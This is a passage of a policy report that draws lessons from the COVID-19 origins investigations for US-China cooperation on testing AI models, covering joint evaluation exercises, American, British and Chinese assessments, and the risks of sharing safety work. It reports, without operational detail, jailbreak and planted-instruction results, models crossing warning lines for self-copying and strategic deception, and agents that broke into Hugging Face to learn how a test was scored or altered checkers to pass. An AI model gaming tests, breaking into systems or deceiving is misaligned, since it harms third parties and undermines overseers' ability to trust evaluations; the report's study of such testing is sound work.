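The arrangement broke down in the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019. EcoHealth owed NIH a report by the end of September. It started the online form in July 2019 but did not submit it until August 2021. NIH should have sent a reminder within 30 days of the deadline, but the auditors found no sign that NIH asked for the report before July 2021. When NIH officials read the report, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had passed the tenfold threshold.

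EcoHealth replied that it had had trouble getting into NIH's online system and had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report. The auditors found nothing to support the first claim, and NIH could not tell whether the second was true. NIH also argued that mentioning a result in an annual report was not immediate notification. The auditors agreed, but found that NIH had never clearly defined "immediate". Their recommendation that NIH define the term is the only one of 15 that the HHS Office of Inspector General still lists as open.

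NIH found similar gaps in EcoHealth's agreements with its partners. It complained to EcoHealth that the agreements did not make clear when reports were due or what they had to contain.

None of this shows that the grant caused the pandemic. NIH does not believe that the experiment had anything to do with SARS-CoV-2, and the auditors did not judge the science. But a report filed on time would have reached NIH about two months before the first known COVID-19 cases, while the Wuhan laboratory was still answering EcoHealth's questions.

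### The notebooks

After the pandemic began, NIH cut off funding before it asked for evidence. On 19 April 2020 it told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan laboratory, citing concerns that the laboratory might have been involved in releasing the virus. Five days later it ended the whole grant for a reason that federal rules did not allow. In July it reinstated the grant but suspended it in the same letter, demanding among other things that outside inspectors visit the laboratory.

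NIH did not ask for the dated laboratory notebooks and original electronic files behind the fourth- and fifth-year reports until November 2021. EcoHealth had a contractual right to examine such records and passed on the request, but the Wuhan laboratory never delivered them. American payments had stopped a year and a half before the request, so the laboratory had little to lose by refusing.

Beijing might have blocked the request at any time after the outbreak. But before the outbreak, EcoHealth could have made yearly copies a condition of payment, and a duplicate set would then have been in New York. Such lapses were common at NIH, regardless of the country. In a separate audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had not received 81 of the 109 audit reports it required from foreign grant recipients.

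In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan laboratory from federal money for ten years, largely because it had not handed over the notebooks. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. That May, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". The bans mean the government will not pay for such experiments, but it also gives up its contractual right to ask what a Chinese laboratory is doing.

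### The joint study of 2021

WHO's member states asked the organisation in May 2020 to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, assuming an animal origin. Two months later, WHO experts went to China to agree on a plan for the research. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) lists a video conference with Shi Zhengli's coronavirus team at the Wuhan laboratory during this visit. Under the plan, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and an international team would then come to review them and plan more.

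The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members and worked for 28 days, from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international members spent the first half in quarantine, working by video. The two sides were formally equal, but the Chinese teams had already collected most of the evidence.

The search for early cases shows why this mattered. According to the joint report, published by WHO (2021), 233 health institutions in Wuhan reviewed 76,253 records of patients with respiratory illness from October and November 2019. They found 92 possible COVID-19 cases, and further tests and review ruled out all of them. The foreign experts could discuss the method and those 92 patients, but they could not tell how many cases the hospitals had missed among the other 76,161. WHO's advisers later noted that the search criteria included particular changes on lung scans, so the search was bound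 to miss milder cases.

Foreign doctors could have checked the work by rereading a random sample of the records, much as American teams sampled buildings at Russian nuclear sites. If the hospitals had wrongly dismissed one record in a hundred, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If they had missed only 20 cases in the whole collection, the chance would have been about 8%.

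The sharpest dispute was over 174 patients who had fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said it had asked for each patient's anonymised records but received only a summary. Individual records would show what investigators had asked each person and how each had answered. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that his foreign colleagues had seen the data in Wuhan but that Chinese law barred them from copying or taking away some of it. Both accounts may be accurate, but viewing a database with its owners present does not allow the same scrutiny as analysing it independently.

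The team considered it likely to very likely that the virus had passed from bats to people through another animal. DW's *WHO says lab leak 'unlikely' cause of pandemic* (2021) reports that the team called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The visitors had toured the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours but relied on the staff's verbal assurances instead of inspecting its safety measures. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had at first not wanted the report to discuss the laboratory. He said they agreed to include it on condition that the report recommend no specific studies of a possible laboratory incident.

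Daszak, who still ran EcoHealth, was the only member from the United States. He knew the Wuhan laboratory better than most outsiders, which was useful, but he was also helping to assess a partner that his organisation had paid and was supposed to have monitored.

On 30 March 2021, the day the report came out, the United States and 13 other governments complained that the experts had lacked access to complete, original data and samples. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data, and a WHO statement quoted him as saying that "all hypotheses remain on the table". China could answer such complaints by pointing out that the study was joint. In *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), a briefing published by China's National Health Commission, the Chinese side said that the joint team had reached consensus on methods,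 main findings and next steps. When WHO proposed a second phase that July, including audits of Wuhan's laboratories, China rejected it.

### The advisory group's report of June 2025

WHO then turned to outside checking, setting up an advisory group of 27 scientists from around the world in November 2021. The group met 52 times but, unlike the commissions that certified the end of smallpox, did not go to the places in question and search for itself. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group concluded that the available evidence favours an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

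Much of the evidence for an animal origin comes from Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. A third of the 174 early patients had a link to it, and many of the others lived nearby. Chinese investigators found the virus in 73 of 923 swabs from its stalls, drains and equipment. Some of the swabs also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. This does not prove the animals were infected, since infected people could have contaminated the same stalls.

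The investigators also tested 457 animals in and around the market, and all tested negative. But few belonged to the species most likely to carry the virus, and sellers had probably removed many live animals before testing began. When SARS reappeared at the end of 2003, Chinese scientists tested 18 animals at a market in Guangdong as the authorities culled them, and found the virus in 14. They then checked farms that supplied the market. No comparable results exist for the farms that supplied Wuhan. Foreign researchers did not see the full genetic data from the Wuhan market swabs until early 2023, three years after the investigators took the swabs.

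The case for a laboratory accident is mostly circumstantial. The outbreak began in a city with a major centre for coronavirus research, and the centre has not opened its records. SARS-CoV-2 also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells and which its closest known relatives lack. In 2018 EcoHealth, with the Wuhan laboratory as a partner, asked a Pentagon agency to fund research that included adding such sites to bat coronaviruses. The agency refused, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. The advisory group notes that these sites also evolve naturally in other coronaviruses. Strong evidence against engineering would not rule out an accident, because a laboratory can also leak a natural virus.

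The main gaps in the evidence are as follows.

| Missing evidence | Who holds it | Result of requests |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 viral sequences from early patients | Chinese researchers, through a national database | Not released |
| Sources and numbers of animals sold at the market | Chinese authorities, if they collected the data | Not provided |
| Staff health and safety records | The Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease-control laboratory | Refused |
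| Notebooks from the American-funded experiments | The Wuhan Institute of Virology | Not delivered |
| Data behind American intelligence reports | US government | Not provided |
| Data behind a German government assessment | German government | Reply promised once the assessment is finished |

China's secrecy is poor evidence of a leak, because China has also withheld information that might clear its laboratories. The missing animal data could strengthen the case for a natural origin, and the laboratory records could strengthen or weaken the case for an accident. China may have wanted to avoid embarrassment over the wildlife trade, or to keep control of the investigation.

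When scientists could share samples, an outside laboratory settled a dispute fairly easily. Italian researchers had reported antibodies to the virus in blood taken in the autumn of 2019, which suggested it had been spreading in Europe before the Wuhan outbreak. WHO arranged for a laboratory in Rotterdam to retest the samples, and the laboratory could not confirm the result. Chinese scientists later reported finding no antibodies in 43,850 samples that Wuhan's blood bank had collected before the outbreak. The joint team had wanted foreign laboratories to take part in that testing, but the published results come only from China.

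The advisory group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked WHO to leave their names off the report, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. The remaining 23 restated their case in *COVID’s origins*, published in Nature. Critics quoted by IPS (2025) thought the report added almost nothing to what a few independent investigators had already found. Four virologists who favour a natural origin are more worried that the argument itself is getting in the way of preparing for the next pandemic (*How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent*, The Conversation, 2025).

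### How each side can blame the other

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the pandemic. By June 2023, four of them and the National Intelligence Council thought an infected animal the most likely source. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons. Almost all of the agencies agreed that nobody had engineered the virus, and they had found no direct evidence of an accident or of the virus in a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency, previously undecided, judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence and reportedly without new intelligence.

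The White House has gone much further than the agencies. In April 2025 it published a web page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. China issued a white paper the same month, saying its part of the search was complete and suggesting the virus had entered the country on frozen food. The advisory group found no evidence for the frozen food suggestion. China also proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries, and its officials have repeatedly named Fort Detrick, a US Army research centre in Maryland.

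Both governments can use the bat virus grant to blame the other. Americans can say that a Chinese laboratory ran the experiments, exceeded an agreed danger threshold and then refused to show its notebooks. The Chinese can answer that an American agency chose and paid for the research, considered its risks in 2016 and again in 2018, and let it continue both times. These claims are all broadly true. The dispute is hard to resolve because EcoHealth, the only organisation that dealt with both sides, had summaries of the experiments but not the original records.

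The joint study led to a similar stalemate. Washington can dismiss its findings because Chinese teams gathered the data, while Beijing can point out that 17 international experts signed them. The United States left WHO in January 2026, which makes another joint investigation even less likely.

### The genome and other early data

Cooperation between scientists was of great value at the start. On 11 January 2020 the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen allowed Edward Holmes, a longtime colleague in Sydney, to post the first full public genome of the virus. Laboratories abroad designed tests from it within days, and by 13 January NIH and the American company Moderna had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. The Wuhan laboratory soon published the genome of a bat virus from its own collection that was 96% identical to the new virus. This pointed to an ultimate origin in bats, though decades of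 evolution separated the two viruses.

Even so, the genome could have come out earlier. A scientist in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to NIH's public database on 28 December 2019. NIH staff asked for missing technical details, received no answer and never published the sequence. Zhang released the genome without waiting for official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Scientists therefore shared the early data more because of personal ties than because of agreements between their governments.

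A viral genome is also unusually easy to check. Any hospital with an infected patient could sequence the virus, so a false version would soon have been exposed. But nobody outside Wuhan can recreate a laboratory notebook or a patient's first interview. Foreign testers can check AI models with public weights much as hospitals could check the genome, by running their own experiments. A developer's internal logs are more like the notebooks, and a rival government could make little use of them after an accident unless someone other than the developer already had a copy.

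## Tests of AI models across borders

Anyone with enough computing power can download and test many Chinese AI models. American and British institutes do this regularly, and Chinese institutions test American models where they can get access to them. Separately, a group of friendly governments has been testing the same models together to see whether their results agree.

### Joint exercises among friendly governments

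The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The change dropped "safety" from the name, as the American institute's renaming had six months earlier. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

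China is not a member but has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, Xi promised cooperation through it across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

The network's first three exercises were as follows.

| Published | Who took part | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in several languages |
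| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain (leading), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Two open-weight models | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine | Open and closed models | Agent tasks on data leaks, fraud and hacking |

In the 2024 pilot, all three institutes ran the same model from Meta on the same benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that their experts met weekly and recorded the settings they had chosen. One setting was temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At zero the model always picks the most probable next word, so two laboratories should get nearly the same answer. The testers also recorded their limits on answer length, because a model cut off halfway through a calculation gets no credit for it. They used two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's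 Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), to see how well the tools worked together.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) that the February 2025 exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Cantonese. The more than 6,000 prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Both an AI model and human readers graded the answers.

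Safeguards held better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human graders. A low score in Telugu, for example, is hard to interpret because the model may be less safe in that language, the translator may have changed the meaning of the request, or the grader may read Telugu badly. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for graders.

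In the July 2025 exercise, Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the cyber tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the aim as aligning their approaches. With agents, the tester also has to choose the agent's tools and decide how long it may keep trying, so two laboratories can get different results in more ways.

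Grading was again difficult. If an agent puts a customer's address in an email to a colleague, for instance, whether that counts as a leak depends on who the colleague is and what the company allows. People and automated graders can disagree over such cases, which is partly why Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) set up their own joint test of routine data handling.

The United States took part in the 2024 pilot but is not listed as a participant in the next two exercises, so the network has done most of its practical work without either of the two leading AI powers. Its other members have learned a good deal about why their scores differ, and NAAIMES (2026) published advice on best practice for independent evaluators in July. But these governments have little reason to suspect one another of rigging a test.

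### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's most advanced models and to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in them.

CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as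 likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement promoted American AI as much as it reported a safety finding. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that CAISI did not include other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which he thinks would have shown that weak safeguards are common in open models. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one model is not enough to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open.

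Later evaluations covered a wider range of Chinese developers. Each time lag in this table is the gap between a model's release date and that of an American model of similar ability.

| Chinese model | Evaluated | CAISI's finding | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, behind leading American ones | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Similar to GPT-5 | 8 months |
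| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026, with UK AISI | Better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, well below the best American models | Not given |

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap where CAISI's chart shows a growing one. CAISI does face political pressure, but not all of its published results favour the United States. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on that model, and estimates a shorter overall lag than CAISI had estimated for DeepSeek two months earlier.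 CAISI would probably have left these findings out if it simply wanted to flatter American companies.

A second government has also tested some of the same models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed American models. On 70 short hacking tasks, each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one from five months before it. UK AISI also had the models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one of these, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

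UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese models seem to be catching up on these tasks. The gap gives companies time to strengthen their defences before similar abilities become available in models whose safeguards anyone can remove. But UK AISI tested only two models for the July comparison, and it warns that they may not show whether Chinese developers can match the large jump in cyber ability that American models made in April 2026.

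CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, within a week of its release and before the planned publication of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

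CAISI and the British institute both put GLM-5.2's lag on short cyber tasks at about four months, using largely different sets of tasks. Britain is an American ally, but its institute has less reason to promote American products than the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The agreement is therefore good evidence that CAISI's figure was not politically motivated.

### Chinese tests of American models

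China's best-known tests come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed Chinese and American models for seven risks, including hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and an AI system copying itself. For each risk, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for danger it considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, crossed the yellow line for copying themselves or for strategic deception.

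These results are from July 2025, before American models became much better at hacking. The laboratory's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used harder hacking scenarios and studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. But it covered only five risks and left out biological and chemical misuse, which Asia Society's analysts thought was one of the easiest subjects on which to begin official talks between the two countries.

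Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, runs a platform that regularly compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models scored above 80 throughout one group of safety tests, according to its *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. On an honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50. By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia's main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

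A Chinese organisation that gives American models the best safety scores is hard to accuse of simple national bias, but it does have other interests. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models, so it is judging competitors. Concordia staff wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with employees of Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose models compete with those Concordia rates. Working closely with a company can teach a tester a great deal, but it also makes a harsh verdict awkward. Both organisations could address these concerns by publishing enough of their questions and settings for others to repeat the tests.

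### Open weights make the testing lopsided

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from the Hugging Face website and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not need the Chinese developers' consent, and the developers could not see the questions or change the models during the test.

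The leading American models are closed, so outsiders must query them through the developer's service, and the developer decides who may use it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese laboratory generally has to go through an intermediary or a partner abroad, and may not be certain which version it is testing. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off access to closed models for foreign nationals, including testers from friendly countries. Chinese researchers can download American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, but these are not the models that worry governments most.

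American testers get more access to American models than ordinary users do. For its tests of hacking and other abilities, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Claude models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, so leaving them on could hide what the model can do. A Chinese laboratory testing the public version might wrongly conclude that an American model lacks an ability that the safeguards are only blocking.

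CAISI reversed the arrangement for its safeguard tests. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards on, as they are for the public, and the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a user's own computer. This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could get from each model, but a much less fair way to compare how careful the companies are, because Z.ai may have filters on its own service that CAISI never tested. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' services could give different results.

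Chinese developers could respond to this imbalance by publishing fewer weights, which would make foreign tests harder but also lose them many of the users who build on their models. So far they do not seem to be doing this. Concordia AI argued in October 2026 that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open weights. The Chinese government could also ask for access to closed American models in return for the openness of Chinese ones, but American officials would probably see this as another request for technology.

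### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

Testers who use different methods can reach different results for the same model. Everyone agreed that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models, for example, but estimates of the gap varied widely.

| Who estimated it | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own benchmark results | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, reading DeepSeek's results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
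| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated networks | More than 7 months |

CAISI contrasted its own estimate of the lag with the two months it inferred from DeepSeek's data. But the company's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the lag at 3 to 6 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes this admission as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore disagreed less than CAISI's comparison suggested.

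To combine its results, CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which makes the odds for Opus about three times as good. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time.

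A single number like this leaves out large differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was within the margin of error of it on two science tests. It was far behind on CAISI's private programming test, PortBench (44% against 60%), on a partly private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%) and on a set of hacking problems (32% against 46%). CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, but a tester who cared mainly about mathematics and science would have found almost no lag.

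CAISI believes that private tests are more reliable, because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects it against accusations that it picked ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But DeepSeek cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see, just as Soviet officials could not redo Washington's secret calculations of Soviet nuclear yields. The two sides could give a set of unused questions to a laboratory they both accept, which would test every model on them and publish the questions afterwards.

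### What a common protocol has to fix

Two institutes could get different scores from the same model even with the same questions. They would first have to agree on exactly which version to test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that takes less memory, because Z.ai seems to serve that form to its users. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had distorted the results. Every foreign tester should do this, since a badly installed model can look much weaker than it is.

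An agent's tools and the amount of work it is allowed to do matter just as much. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token limits. These differences can easily affect scores by more than the gaps companies advertise. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims 74.2% on another programming test, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, but a lead that small doesn't show which model is better. CAISI's margin of error on SWE-Bench Verified is around two points.

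Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a laboratory that reports the average will score it at 20%, while one that allows five tries and counts any success has about a two in three chance of recording the task as solved. This could change a safety decision. If Kimi K3's true success rate on "The Last Ones" is the one in ten that the institutes observed, a tester who ran it only three times would have had a 73% chance of never seeing it finish.

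Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. When CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores on those tests were 5–10% higher than without it. Among leading models, the prompt alone can therefore determine whether a model seems to match the best in the world. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. A rival government may not want to make the other side's model look good, so the protocol should let each developer supply its preferred prompt and settings and require the tester to report results with and without them.

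Cheating is the least settled of these matters. A model may pass a programming test by finding the answers online or altering the program that checks its work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cyber test, and METR, an independent testing organisation, concluded that the break-in was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. One laboratory might count such a run as a success because it shows real hacking skill, while another might count it as a failure because the model did not do the task. Either choice could be reasonable, but the laboratories' scores would not be comparable. The simplest solution is to report cheating separately, so that readers can see the totals with and without those runs counted as successes, though someone would still have to read the records of the runs to find the cheating.

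Even a careful institute can get two different scores for the same model. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the browser test, with a margin of error of 0.9. The joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later gave it 24% and did not explain the difference. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but if two rivals had agreed on a danger threshold of 23%, they would have had no way to settle whether a model with these two scores had crossed it.

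Washington and Beijing could start their planned exchange of testing practices by having CAISI and a Chinese laboratory run such a protocol on V4 Pro, whose weights both already have. That would show how much of the disagreement comes from the testers. To measure the gap between V4 Pro and the best American models, the Chinese laboratory would also need to test the American models, which would require permission from their developers and probably from Washington.

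## Which AI safety work could be shared, split or duplicated

American and Chinese testers could compare results on DeepSeek V4 Pro at little risk, because anyone can already download the model. Other safety work would reveal more. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of doing safety work with a rival state, and rate four kinds of work on each risk.

### Four risks

The first is capability spillover, in which safety work makes AI systems more capable as a side effect. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. This can make the model both safer and more capable. A state may dislike spillover even when both sides gain equally, because it wants the new ability for itself or wants nobody to have it.

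A relative gain is a benefit that helps the rival more. RAND gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a few cases, interpretability discoveries have led to designs that need less computing power but are no safer. Chinese developers would have the most use for these designs because American chip controls limit their computing power.

Safety work can also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers estimating what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's power grid need to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would share that with a rival.

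The last risk is sabotage. A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly built software, or use borrowed computers for something harmful. Both governments already suspect each other's products. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The US Defense Department and other agencies keep Chinese models out of government systems, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026).

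### Why verification and protocols look easier

The four kinds of work are verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. This is how Bucknall and colleagues rate them.

| Work | Capability spillover | Relative gain | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
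| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation because they put into writing what both sides already know, such as what counts as an incident or what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Neither side needs access to the other's models. The main danger is that a state could steer a standard to favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese officials holding foreign firms to telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely pushed through, but consider such cases exceptional.

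Protocol work can be very slow. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Xiao works, has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Among other things, the two have produced three reports on what AI terms mean. That is little for nearly seven years, but the work is useful because testers who mean different things by "loss of control" cannot compare results.

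Verification comes next because each side only checks claims that the other has already made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Similarly, a method for confirming how much computing went into training a model need not help anyone train a better one. Governments also have a reason to develop such methods jointly, because each is more likely to accept a device that its own engineers helped to design.

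Some verification is much more sensitive. Engineers who build checks into chips may need to know the chips in detail, and inspectors in a data centre would see how its owners protect it. A partner could also plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find faults in them. Their low ratings apply best to research on methods, since sending inspectors into a rival's data centres would be a far bigger step.

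Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. Sharing computers is a problem because a cluster of chips that can test a model can also train one. Software for running tests is much less sensitive, and Britain and Singapore have already published theirs.

Evaluations are difficult because testers have to get a model's best performance out of it to learn how much harm it could do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some reasoning models. RAND points out that a test of hacking ability could also help to train a model to hack. Writing good test questions about biological or nuclear misuse also takes specialist knowledge that governments guard.

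Asia Society's analysts want official talks to start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for such misuse among the hardest to share. The two views are compatible if officials compare which dangers they test for and what result would stop a release, without sharing the test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues also did not try to measure benefits in their ratings. Protocols are safe to share largely because neither side contributes anything new, so neither learns much. The four areas are also broad. Within evaluations, few secrets are revealed by tests for bias or false statements, or by research into why tests go wrong, for instance because a model saw the questions during training. It therefore makes more sense to decide task by task than to accept or reject evaluations as a whole.

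### What the proposals ask of each side

The main proposals differ in how closely the two countries would work together.

| Proposal | Who would do what | How each side would check the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Each state makes its own systems safe; the two exchange testing methods and warnings | By judging in conversation how well the other understands a risk |
| Castro, of ITIF | Researchers from both countries report incidents and attack models together | By working side by side |
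| Xiao | A joint technical working group compares methods; agencies name emergency contacts | Through regular meetings |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | The two states agree red lines and risk rules, then bring in other nuclear powers | Not specified |
| CICIR, a Chinese foreign policy institute | China and the United States lead, and others join a common framework | Not specified |
| No sharing | Each state does all its own work | By intelligence and by testing public models |

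Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Nobody looking at "think step by step" as a testing trick could have been sure how much it would later add to models' abilities. Where a direct exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would have officials discuss their general approach to testing. He also thinks the United States could learn from China's experience of requiring developers to register and test their models, without copying its censorship.

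RAND's contingency frameworks are more tentative. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), they start from the premise that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests, and they propose five lines of effort to keep it open. American planners would prepare for cooperation now and settle its terms later. That makes sense if a serious accident could suddenly create demand for cooperation, since a government without a plan would have to improvise.

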